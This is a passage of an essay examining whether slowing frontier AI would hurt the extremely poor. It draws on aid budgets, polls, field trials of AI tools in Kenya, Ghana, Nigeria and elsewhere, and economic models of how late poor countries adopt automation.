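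Fabre estimated the tax each country would need to close its poverty gap in 2030. The estimates understate how hard this would be for poor countries, because they assume that governments know exactly who is poor, that collecting and paying out money is free, and that taxes, however high, don't reduce work or investment. The results below use the poverty line of $2.15 a day.

| Where | Growth per person a year, 2022–2030 | Tax needed to close the gap |
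|---|---|---|
| Five poorest countries | 3% | More than 100% of income above $6.85 a day |
| Low-income countries, average | 3% | 70% of income above $6.85 a day |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, average | 3% | 49% of income above $6.85 a day |
| Nigeria | 3% | 20% of income above $6.85 a day |
| India | 3% | 156% of income above $18.15 a day |
| India | 5.5% | 36% of income above $18.15 a day |
| India | 7% | 10% of income above $18.15 a day |

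Ending poverty in the poorest places would require a tax above 100%, so Fabre concludes that neither growth nor radical redistribution at home would be enough there by 2030. In Madagascar, average consumption after eight years of 3% growth would be $2.02 a day, so sharing everything equally would leave the whole country below the poverty line. Even 3% is optimistic. Among the eight countries with average consumption below $3 a day, the highest growth rate before the pandemic was 2.4% a year, and the average was negative.

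The Indian figures show how growth and redistribution work together. Faster growth leaves fewer people to pay and more people to tax, so the tax needed to end poverty falls from unthinkable at 3% growth to ordinary at 7%. Newer survey data put Indian poverty much lower than the data Fabre used, so India can probably fund this itself already. Middle-income countries in general could also close much of their poverty gap. Fabre cites earlier research in which a 50% tax on incomes above $10 a day, plus money now spent on fossil-fuel subsidies and the military, would close 77% of the global gap at the poverty lines then in use, with the rest having to come from abroad.

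### What rich countries pay

The transfers needed to end poverty are small relative to the world economy. Fabre estimates them at 0.14% of global income if donors knew exactly whom to pay. Sahoo and colleagues' more realistic programme would cost 0.47% of the GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Wealthy countries could finance that without much difficulty, but they have been cutting aid.

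Aid from OECD donors was $223 billion in 2023. It fell to $215.1 billion in 2024 and $174.3 billion in 2025 (OECD 2026). The 2025 drop was 23.1% after inflation, the largest ever recorded. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their aid, making 2025 the first year in which the five largest donors all did so.

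OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that aid will fall another 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion on a slightly different measure, and keep falling to 2028. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025 and is projected to fall by a further 11.6%, to its lowest level since the early 2000s. Spending on malaria control may be almost 60% lower in 2026 than in 2024. The OECD describes the cuts as policy choices made under pressure from strained budgets, geopolitical tension and the wish to spend more on defence and domestic priorities. Aid would have risen slightly if donors had kept giving the same share of their income.

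The remaining aid is spread across many purposes. Donors spent $23 billion of their 2025 aid on housing refugees at home. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, much of it in loans from European Union institutions, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Direct aid to all of sub-Saharan Africa came to $29.2 billion, less than the roughly $32 billion that the simulated cash programme would cost in the Congo alone.

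These figures bear on the third premise of the argument against a slowdown, that nothing cheaper or sooner would do the same for the poor as frontier AI. Rich countries could end most extreme poverty with money they have, so the premise is false as a claim about what is possible, but it looks much better as a forecast. How much poor people would lose through a delay depends on what they would otherwise receive, which on present trends is less aid every year. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract from AI's benefit the gains from a cash programme that nobody is going to fund.

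But the same record counts against expecting governments to tax AI companies and share the proceeds with the poor abroad. Rich countries gave 0.25% of their national income in aid in 2003 and 0.26% in 2025. The share rose in between and then fell back, even though these countries became considerably richer. If AI doubled their national income and they kept giving the same share, aid would reach about $350 billion a year. That would be a large gain, but even if donors spent all of it on cash, it would fall short of the roughly $500 billion that the cash programme would cost at today's $3.00 poverty line.

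### Polls and budgets

Voters in rich countries say they would give more. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone polled 14,150 people in 18 countries in January and February 2026, and Sahoo and colleagues report the results. In the nine OECD countries, 73.5% supported rich countries giving 0.5% of their GDP as aid to the governments of poor countries, and 70.7% supported giving the money directly to people. When told to suppose that extreme poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 0.5% of their income, 59.5% said they would give that share themselves.

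By the OECD's figures, 0.5% of donors' national income is about $335 billion a year, enough to cover the $304 billion programme at the old $2.15 line and about two-thirds of the programme at the new one. Other surveys have had similar results. CNRS News' *Citizens of the world on the same wavelength* (2026) reports nearly universal support for measures to redistribute wealth globally, though support is stronger in Europe than in the United States, which has made the largest aid cuts.

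Budgets look so different partly because of how the poll questions were asked. Respondents could say yes without choosing which tax to raise or which hospital to delay. The question about personal giving also removed the usual excuses by telling people to assume that everyone else would pay and that the plan would work, assurances real donors don't have. If people gave as they said they would, private donations for extreme poverty would be well over $100 billion a year. GiveDirectly, one of the best-known ways to give to people in extreme poverty, delivered $146 million in 2025.

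Voters who sincerely favour more aid may still choose a candidate on the basis of rent, jobs or immigration because they care more about those issues. Politicians in rich countries seldom campaign on helping the poor abroad, so few voters get the chance to reward it. The people who lose out when a government cuts aid cannot vote in its elections. Many people also think their country is already generous. Polls by KFF, an American health-research organisation, have repeatedly found that Americans on average guess that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget. The true share before the cuts was about 1%.

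The polls still make it hard to argue that voters in rich countries would revolt against a larger aid budget. They suggest that a government that wanted to increase aid could do so, but they are weak grounds for predicting that any government will.

### Private money and AI fortunes

A few very rich people might pay if governments won't. In Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* (2026), a memo published in August, Homi Kharas, Michael Faye and colleagues propose that wealthy donors provide $1 billion a year for five years, and that a willing government, perhaps with matching funds, run a cash programme across its whole country. The donors and the government would agree in advance how to define success, and independent experts would check the results. If the trial worked, others could copy it elsewhere. Faye co-founded GiveDirectly, and another contributor to the memo, Joshua Blumenstock, helped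 to write *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, so the proposal comes from people who already favour giving people cash.

A national trial would fill the largest gap in the evidence, because the trials so far have covered villages and counties. But $1 billion a year would not be enough for Togo, a country of about nine million people, where the simulated programme needs $1.5 billion a year even at the old poverty line. A trial on that budget would need a smaller country, a large contribution from the government or a less ambitious target.

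An earlier plan, Brookings' *A purpose-driven fund to end extreme poverty by 2030*, would have governments create a new international fund for cash transfers or give the job to the World Bank. The new memo's plan could begin without that kind of agreement. Economists at the World Inequality Lab want governments to do far more. *The Global Justice Report*, from the Global Justice Project, proposes global taxes on wealth and high incomes, and a fund that would spend an average of 10.3% of world GDP a year until 2060 on climate investment, health, education and payments to countries. Current aid and the budgets of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank together come to less than 0.4%. Governments that are cutting aid budgets of a quarter of one per cent seem unlikely to agree to spend 10%.

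The fortunes that people are making from AI have given the idea of private funding new life. Miliband, the head of the International Rescue Committee, an aid charity, puts his hope in what the technology itself can do for the poor. Other people put theirs in the fortunes. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, as Fortune reported from its October 2026 filing to go public, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*

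How much this could do for the poor depends on the value of the shares and on where the money goes. Every $100 billion given would pay for the Brookings trial twenty times over, or for about ten weeks of the full programme at the $3.00 line. Invested at a 4% return, it would produce $4 billion a year, less than 1% of the programme's annual cost. A promise to give money away doesn't commit the founders to giving it to the extremely poor, and those who fear an AI catastrophe may well prefer to spend much of it on preventing one.

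Such pledges give poor people a stake in the success of AI companies, at least in principle. If a slowdown lowered the value of Anthropic's shares, its founders would have less to give, and that loss should count against the slowdown. But the founders could reduce the loss by giving sooner. If they sell shares and donate the proceeds this year, the money can reach families in Malawi even if the next model is late.

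## What AI tools have done so far in poor countries

Poor people can also benefit from AI without anyone giving them money. Many already use AI tools, or have a teacher, nurse or farm adviser who does. Trials of some of these tools are the most direct evidence on whether AI makes poor people better off. They also help test the premise that a slowdown would postpone all of AI's gains, because some gains come from models that companies have already released.

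### The World Bank's case for AI

The fullest optimistic account is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which covers the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The Bank argues that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It reasons that poor countries have too few doctors, agronomists, teachers and skilled officials, and that training more can take generations, while AI on a phone could give millions of people access to some of that knowledge much sooner.

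According to the World Bank's press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI can compress a century of development into a decade only if governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Those gaps are wide in sub-Saharan Africa, where nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, and nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Closing them would speed up development even without AI, so AI would deserve only part of the credit.

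The Bank also estimated how many jobs generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, could change. In low- and middle-income countries, 4.5% of jobs are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries. Another 16.2% could become markedly more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. The remaining jobs, about four in five, would change little, and most of the extremely poor probably do such jobs, like farming by hand.

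The Bank advises poor countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and data, and try to advance the technology only later. For the most part, it does not want them to build frontier models. It puts particular hope in "small AI", which means tools that work where electricity, internet access and smartphones are scarce. Some are compact models that run on a phone without a connection. One of these, Nuru, diagnosed diseased crop leaves better than government farm advisers. Others are large models on distant computers that people can reach by text message or an ordinary phone call.

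The Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, creating more and better jobs or improving services at scale is hard to find. Most of the existing evidence comes from trials that each tested one tool in one place.

### Advice for shopkeepers and farmers

More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so a free business adviser could in principle help many people. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested one in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 small business owners, including food sellers, farmers and car washers, and gave half of them, chosen at random, an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The trial lasted from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management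 Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

The AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of the advice. For example, if the adviser suggests both cutting prices and finding a cheaper supplier, an experienced trader may know that her margins are too thin to cut prices and only look for a supplier, while a struggling one cuts prices and loses money. If the weaker owners are also the poorer ones, a tool like this could widen inequality even if it raised average incomes.

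Farmers have done better, mainly with simpler technology. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI forecasts of the monsoon let smallholders plan for the season ahead. Some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third and others saved up to $560 each, though the typical farmer gained less. The Bank estimates that monsoon forecasts bring more than half the benefit of large irrigation schemes, which cost far more to build. AI weather models can run on a laptop, although training them takes a lot of computing power.

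A phone service that advises farmers in another Indian state, Odisha, costs as little as 15 cents per farmer a year, compared with $30–35 for in-person advice. A randomised evaluation in 2025 found that the service improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. But the service started in 2018 and added AI later, so much of the gain may come from timely advice rather than from AI.

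The largest reported gains in farming are also the least reliable. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser available in seven African countries, harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not. But the comparison was not randomised, and the Bank warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers or have more money for fertiliser. A chatbot can also cause harm by confidently recommending the wrong pesticide dose, and a family that grows its own food may go hungry after one failed harvest.

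### Tutors and teachers

AI tutoring has some of the most encouraging evidence. The Bank cites a review of randomised experiments in which about 30 sessions raised learning by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread). The Bank equates this gain with at least half a year of ordinary schooling in a poor country.

This average may not be a good guide to poor countries, because it combines 17 estimates from six studies and ten of those estimates come from American schools. The two African studies found larger effects. A maths tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations, and a chatbot in Nigeria raised them by 0.31. The Ghanaian pupils used the tutor for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. The Bank says they gained nearly a year of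 learning, but its conversion rate gives 1.7 years, so "years of schooling" is a loose measure. The Bank also warns that published results from a few small pilots may overstate the average effect.

A trial in Türkiye tested two AI tutors, one that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and another with safeguards to protect learning. Pupils did better in practice sessions with either, but when the researchers took the tutors away, those who had used the unrestricted version did worse than pupils who had never had one, apparently because they had let the AI do the thinking. The safeguards reduced this harm. The Nigerian and Turkish trials both used GPT-4, so whether pupils gain or lose seems to depend more on supervision and design than on which model a school uses.

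AI may also help by saving teachers time. In a field experiment in Brazil, when software graded essays, teachers spent more time discussing writing with pupils, and scores on a college entrance exam rose. In Sierra Leone, teachers preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web because it gave more relevant answers and used less mobile data. Their preference is weaker evidence of benefit than a gain in learning would be. Better schooling takes years to raise incomes, so even a successful AI tutor would do little to reduce the poverty rate this decade.

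### Clinics

The best evidence on AI in ordinary medical care comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes during a visit and alerts them only when it detects a possible mistake. In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI, which took part in the study and whose model runs the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the paper on that study, reports that the effect grew once Penda encouraged staff to use the tool.

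Fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. A later trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without the AI, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Even if the 23% is right, the tool would prevent treatment failure in only about one patient in 200. It did improve clinicians' notes and decisions, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and the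 researchers found no sign that it was unsafe.

A rare diagnosis could matter enormously to one family but barely change the trial's 14-day average. Michigan Public (2026), which names the model as GPT-4o, interviewed a clinical officer who had heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits the AI with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Some medical models have failed when moved to a new country. Developers in the United Kingdom built a model to sort patients with suspected Covid-19, and its accuracy fell sharply on data from Viet Nam, where patients differed from those in the UK. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics made the photographs unlike its training images. In Nigeria, a chatbot recommended too many laboratory tests, a level of testing better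 suited to Los Angeles. It also did not reliably spot diagnoses that health workers had missed, and the workers struggled to tell its good advice from its bad.

AI has the clearest advantage in reading medical images, partly because low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists between them. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI eye screening saw about 40% more patients a day. But more screening does not always find many more sick people. In Nigerian lung-health camps, adding AI-read X-rays to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases of tuberculosis and raised costs considerably.

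Reliable evidence on AI in frontline care is scarce. A 2026 review screened more than 280,000 papers and found nearly 10,000 on AI in health. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline staff on real patients in a low-resource setting, and 17 of those measured its effect on patients, the quality or quantity of care, or costs. Researchers have begun testing newer models, but not always on patients. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases.

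### Finding poor families by phone

AI can also help governments decide who should get money. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo had to pay poor people quickly, without visiting them and without a full register of who was poor. The government and a team of researchers used mobile phone records and satellite images to rank every mobile subscriber by predicted poverty, then sent mobile money to those predicted to be poorest. According to the World Bank, this missed fewer poor people than choosing the poorest areas would have.

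A trial in Bangladesh had weaker results. The government and GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest 21% of households in a population of 106,000. Researchers trained one model on more than 1,500 features of phone use, and another on a survey of what each household owned, much like a proxy means test. If each method selected 21% of households, the phone model would reach 32% of the poor ones, the asset survey 52% and a lottery 21%.

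The two results are consistent because phone records were compared with different alternatives, a crude guess by district in Togo and a visit to every home in Bangladesh. Phone records therefore look valuable in an emergency, when nobody has time for visits, but look like a poor substitute for a survey in a permanent programme. They cost much less to collect, but some of the poorest people have no phone, so they would be missing from the data however advanced the AI was.

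### Who uses AI

Usage data, unlike trials, show who has taken up AI tools without researchers providing them. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) divided each country's share of use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means average use for a country's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, and use rose with national income. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of all ChatGPT use, and 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

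AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But office workers and students probably make up much of that traffic, and most extremely poor people are far behind them in adopting AI.

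*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looks at who gains within each country. Fan and Nguyen took samples of about a million Claude conversations at a time, matched each conversation to an occupation, and used local wages to estimate the value of the time saved. They put the worldwide total at about $2.7 trillion a year, though it could be anywhere from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

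They then built an index of how concentrated that value is in better-paid occupations. The index is 0 if each occupation's share of the value matches its share of jobs, and close to 1 if almost all of the value goes to the best-paid occupations. Under the usual formula for such an index, a country where the top 5% of workers shared all the value equally would score 0.95. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up fewer than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so nearly everyone else, including most farmers, gains almost nothing directly.

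The index covers only Claude, which has attracted a lot of programmers, and it leaves out China and use through other companies' software. It also records whose work the AI helped with, which isn't always who benefits. If a Tanzanian doctor uses Claude to check a drug dose, the index counts the time saved as a professional's, though the patient may live on $2 a day. The gap may be starting to close. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months.

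### What would continue under a pause

The trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Türkiye used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts and poverty predictions used older kinds of AI that find patterns in data and don't write text. In procurement records from many countries, 78.5% of government AI systems used these older predictive or optimisation methods and only 7.6% used generative AI. All of these tools would stay in use during a pause in frontier development.

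Developers could also spend a pause adapting today's models for people who don't yet have them. The trials described here probably understate what those models could do, because none tested the best models on sale in late 2026, which are far better than GPT-4o. A better model might have given the struggling Kenyan shopkeepers safer advice, for instance.

Whether still more capable models would add much depends on what is holding the gains back.

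| Use | AI in the trial | What limited the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya | GPT-4 | Weaker owners acted on advice that did not help them |
| Clinical support, Kenya | GPT-4o | Few patients got worse with or without it |
| Tutoring, Türkiye | GPT-4 | Pupils used it as a shortcut |
| Cash targeting, Bangladesh | Machine learning on phone records | Phone habits revealed little about poverty |

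Better models could plausibly help with the first row and perhaps the third, since a more capable AI tutor might notice that a pupil is only copying answers. They might also work better in small languages. More than 75% of low-income and lower-middle-income governments that answered a World Bank survey named weak AI support for local languages as an important barrier. But developers can improve that support with more text and speech in those languages, even if the most advanced models don't get better.

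Other obstacles have little to do with AI. In Rwanda, researchers tried to have a model listen to consultations and decide on referrals, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over some of the labour in 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks were judged automatable under American conditions but not under local ones. Garg and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to machinery, digital records and connected systems. These are a model's judgments rather than observations of workplaces, but they help predict which firms use technology. More than half of the tasks that poor countries could automate called for simple rule-following software.

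The gains that most clearly need better models, such as a new malaria drug or a cheap robot that can do farm work, can't be measured in field trials yet. They could be far larger than anything in the table, but they would take longer to arrive, because a drug that AI designs still has to go through human trials, which the Bank mentions as a possible bottleneck. Delaying frontier AI could therefore harm poor people only a little at first but much more later.

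### Does frontier progress make older AI cheap?

Defenders of rapid progress reasonably reply that although poor people rarely use the newest model, its development may get them an older one sooner. When a company releases a better model, the price of the previous one tends to fall. Engineers can also use a large model's answers to train a small one that does nearly as well and runs on a phone. On this view, a pause today would delay the cheap phone tutors of the next few years, so it would be wrong to count only the tools that already exist.

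The World Bank's evidence partly supports this. Advanced models have become much cheaper to use, and developers usually make small AI tools by adapting larger ones. Cheaper models would help most with tools like chatbot assistants, which are among the more expensive to run for millions of people and which poor countries have barely started using.

A pause would not stop prices from falling, because engineers could keep making small models out of existing large ones, and better chips and software would keep cutting the cost of running them. It would, however, remove some of the competitive pressure on prices and prevent cheap versions of capabilities that nobody has built yet. Price is also not the main obstacle for every tool. The Ghanaian maths tutor costs about $5 a pupil, so free AI could save a school no more than that, and the school would still need phones, a signal and an adult to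 keep the sessions going.

Better frontier models don't guarantee cheap access either. The share of notable new models that developers release for anyone to download and adapt has been falling since 2020. The Bank also notes that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers and that nobody knows how long low prices will last. If investors stopped funding the losses, the price of a WhatsApp adviser could rise even while frontier models kept improving.

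## Economic models of whether AI growth reaches poor countries

Trials can only test tools that already exist. The growth that AI leaders promise would come mostly from machines taking over much of the work in rich economies, and nobody can run an experiment on that. Economists use models instead. Some models imply that AI will add a few cents a day to a poor African's income over ten years, and others that it will eventually make that person several times richer.

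### How growth in rich countries could help or hurt the poor

If AI makes medicines, phones and solar panels cheaper to produce, a family in Malawi can buy more of them on the same income. How much this helps depends on the share of its budget the family spends on them, and most of the budget goes on food. If such goods took up a tenth of the budget and their prices halved, the family would save 5% of its spending, or about 10 cents a day for someone living on $1.95.

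Poor countries can also copy ideas. Karthik Tadepalli, a development economist who now works in AI safety, expects most of AI's long-run effect to come from things AI helps to invent. *Six takes on AI and global development* (Tadepalli 2026) gives the example of farm research, which concentrates on American crops because studying poor countries' crops usually costs too much to be worthwhile. If AI made that research cheap, farmers who had never used a chatbot could plant better seeds.

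Firms in poor countries could use AI and robots themselves, or foreign companies could build automated factories there. Demand for the minerals used in robots and data centres could raise export earnings. Migrants might send more money home if pay rises where they work, but would send less if machines took their jobs. Governments and donors could also give away part of the gains, but that looks unlikely while aid budgets are falling.

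The same growth could harm poor countries by taking away export jobs. Their garment factories compete on low wages, and a robot that sews cheaply in Texas would remove that advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warned that AI and related technologies threaten to reverse what developing countries have gained from half a century of joining the world economy. These technologies tend to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, the main things poor countries sell, and to create winner-takes-all markets that favour rich countries. Tadepalli thinks countries can already no longer grow by exporting services such as call-centre work, though he doubts that many could have followed India in doing so anyway.

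Poor countries could also find it harder to borrow. If data centres and robot factories in rich countries earn very high returns, savers will put their money there, and interest rates will rise everywhere. For every two-percentage-point rise in rates, a government with debt equal to half of GDP would pay an extra 1% of GDP a year in interest once it had refinanced. Tadepalli, who says he finds international macroeconomics hard, worries that this could push the weakest governments into default long before AI's benefits arrive.

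### A model in which poor countries automate later

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, presents a model by Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. He assumes that *transformative AI*, which automates enough work to speed up growth sharply, has arrived, and works out what happens to countries that put it to productive use later than others.

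The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, and either a person or a machine does each one:

output = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

In a model where every task is necessary, doing more of one task can't make up for skipping another. If machines do 40% of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 32%, because the same workers still have to do the other 60%. If machines do 90%, doubling them raises output by 87%. If machines do every task, output doubles, and the economy can use the extra output to build more machines. Growth therefore speeds up as machines do a larger share of the tasks.

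Latham-Proença counts China among the leading economies. In the central case, machines take over every remaining task in these economies in 15 years. The share of these tasks done by machines rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. Growth in these economies starts at 2% a year, reaches 7.7% when machines have taken over half of the tasks that people now do, and reaches 18% when they have taken over all of them.

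Poor countries follow the same path some years later, mainly because firms buy machines only when machines are cheaper than people. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. A worker in Seattle costs $65,000, so the robot saves the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the robot would lose the employer $48,000. The Lilongwe firm has to wait until robots get much cheaper. The *adoption lag*, the years by which it trails the Seattle firm, depends on how fast that happens:

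lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If costs halve every three years and labour is 32 times cheaper in Lilongwe, the lag is about 15 years. But the wage gap overstates the lag, because a worker with worse tools usually gets less done in a day. Poor countries also pay higher interest on machines and often lack reliable power and engineers to run them, which lengthens the lag. The central case assumes an overall disadvantage of about tenfold, which gives a lag of ten years.

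Latham-Proença checked this against the history of 25 technologies in 139 countries, compiled by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. The internet reached slow countries about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight. Widespread use takes longer. Smartphones, which are far cheaper than factory robots, took roughly 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Latham-Proença calls ten years a conservative guess.

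### What the model implies for poor countries

After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China would be about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. At full automation, AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 18%. The late adopters miss ten years of those extra 16 percentage points, which lowers their income by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 4.95.

Latham-Proença estimates that cutting the adoption lag from ten years to nine once the takeoff has begun would be worth $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. This does not measure what poor countries would gain if frontier AI arrived a year sooner. He also converts the gain into 115 million lives using Coefficient Giving's rates for trading income against lives, so that figure represents extra income, not a count of deaths prevented.

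"Five times lower" sounds as if AI would make poor countries poorer, but it compares them with a world in which they adopt the technology at once. The model's equations also give the incomes themselves, and against a world without an AI boom even the late adopters do very well:

| Path for low- and middle-income countries outside China | Average yearly income after 25 years |
|---|---|
| Today's starting point | $4,200 |
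| Ordinary growth, no AI boost | About $7,800 |
| AI boost ten years late | About $22,000 |
| AI boost at once | About $108,000 |

Latham-Proença makes the same point, writing that the takeoff eventually benefits everyone "by an enormous amount". The leading economies would end up about 23 times as rich as they were at the start, and the late adopters about five times as rich. A defender of rapid AI progress can fairly say that, on this model, poor countries gain hugely even though inequality rises sharply.

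However, the late adopters get nothing from AI for the first ten years. Their growth stays at 2.5% a year, the ordinary rate Latham-Proença assumes, and comes near the 20% in Amodei's dream scenario only around year 25. Even 2.5% is optimistic for the countries where most extremely poor people live. Latham-Proença cites World Bank data showing that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa shrank by 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024. If that underlying rate continued and the AI boost were added to it, someone on $1.95 a day whose income followed the regional average would cross the $3.00 line about 21 years after the takeoff began. With no lag, it would take about 11 years.

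### What happens after the gap opens

The model stops at year 25, and Latham-Proença describes four things that could happen next. Growth could stay high everywhere, which would make the fivefold gap permanent. If the boost faded, poor countries would still be getting the last of it after rich ones had slowed, and the gap would close. If growth kept accelerating without limit, the leading countries might set the rules for everyone else, or income differences might stop mattering. He thinks this case is too hard to analyse.

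In the best of the four outcomes, poor countries grow faster than the leaders and catch up. Latham-Proença concedes that if anyone were confident of this, the right policy would be to speed AI up and not worry about catch-up growth. But he thinks catching up would require growth to come from ideas that countries can copy for free, whereas the gains in the model come from machines that someone owns and sells. The better seeds and medicines Tadepalli describes are closer to copyable ideas, so they disagree partly about what AI will mostly produce.

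Critics have also disputed the ten-year lag from both sides. Commenting on a draft, Rasmus Andersen pointed out that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, including electricity. If the same happened with AI, they would have a lower ceiling on automation as well as a later start. If they never automated more than half of their remaining tasks, their AI boost would settle at 5.7 points a year instead of 16, and the gap would keep widening by about a tenth every year. Latham-Proença agrees that his assumption of complete catch-up in automation is probably too optimistic.

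Others think AI itself will shorten the lag. A Nigerian firm that can't find chemical engineers might run a plant with an AI's help. Regulation and trade unions in rich countries could also slow automation there, and growth in rich countries could raise demand for poor countries' exports. Latham-Proença accepts that all of these are possible but doubts that they outweigh the effect of expensive machines and cheap labour. He expects the extra demand for exports to be mostly for minerals, energy and tourism, and sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would do better after robots than before.

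### Getting the machines

In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (October 2026), the same author, writing as Rafael Proenca, considers what poor countries could do about the lag. He argues that after a takeoff most growth will come from robots doing useful work, so poor countries should try to own more robots. He calls the situation he describes close to the worst case.

In that case, poor countries face a trap. Exporting gets harder, so they earn fewer dollars to buy foreign equipment, and their firms lose contact with the demanding customers who used to push them to improve. Investors prefer rich countries, so borrowing costs more. The early stage of the takeoff also helps them little, because it automates office work. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would still lack roads, trucks and houses even if it had huge AI-powered law and consulting industries. The resulting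 low investment means low output, which leaves little to invest the following year.

People would still get some benefits, including cheap chatbots, better drugs and better education, but most would have badly paid jobs using old technology.

Proenca proposes finding whatever stops particular firms from buying productive machines and using policy to remove it. Once some firms invest, higher incomes can pay for more investment. Tadepalli, who admires the plan, thinks the largest barrier is money. Governments would have to borrow abroad or make their own citizens save, as some East Asian governments did by holding interest rates on savings very low so that businesses could borrow cheaply. Machines have an advantage over schooling as a route to growth, because a country can import them in months while a child takes years to educate. But a family living on $1.95 a day has almost nothing to save,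 so the poorest countries would depend heavily on foreign lenders when loans were most expensive.

### If AI does office work but not physical work

Latham-Proença's conclusions depend on robots learning to do most physical work. He says that if AI automates only office work, his main point becomes much less important, because poor countries could specialise in making physical things.

*What will AI do to global inequality* uses the Heckscher-Ohlin model, a standard trade model in which countries export goods that rely on the resources they have in abundance. For example, Bangladesh, where few workers have much formal schooling, exports t-shirts, while Taiwan exports microchips. If AI could do any skilled job and its supply grew without limit, skilled work would become plentiful and its pay would fall. Unskilled work would still be scarce and needed alongside skilled work, so its pay would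 rise. Since rich countries have more skilled workers, average wages in rich and poor countries would move closer together.

The income gap between rich and poor countries still widens, because the profits from AI go to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres. In this model, AI narrows the gap only if poor countries receive about two-thirds of the profits, but they own only a few per cent of AI capital. They still grow richer in absolute terms, which matters more to the argument about extreme poverty than the gap does.

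The analysis assumes that AI owners can keep prices well above their costs. If competition pushed the price of an AI accountant down to the cost of the electricity it used, most of the gain would go to users, some of them in poor countries. The model also leaves out growth and investment. Differences in skill account for only about half of the income differences between countries.

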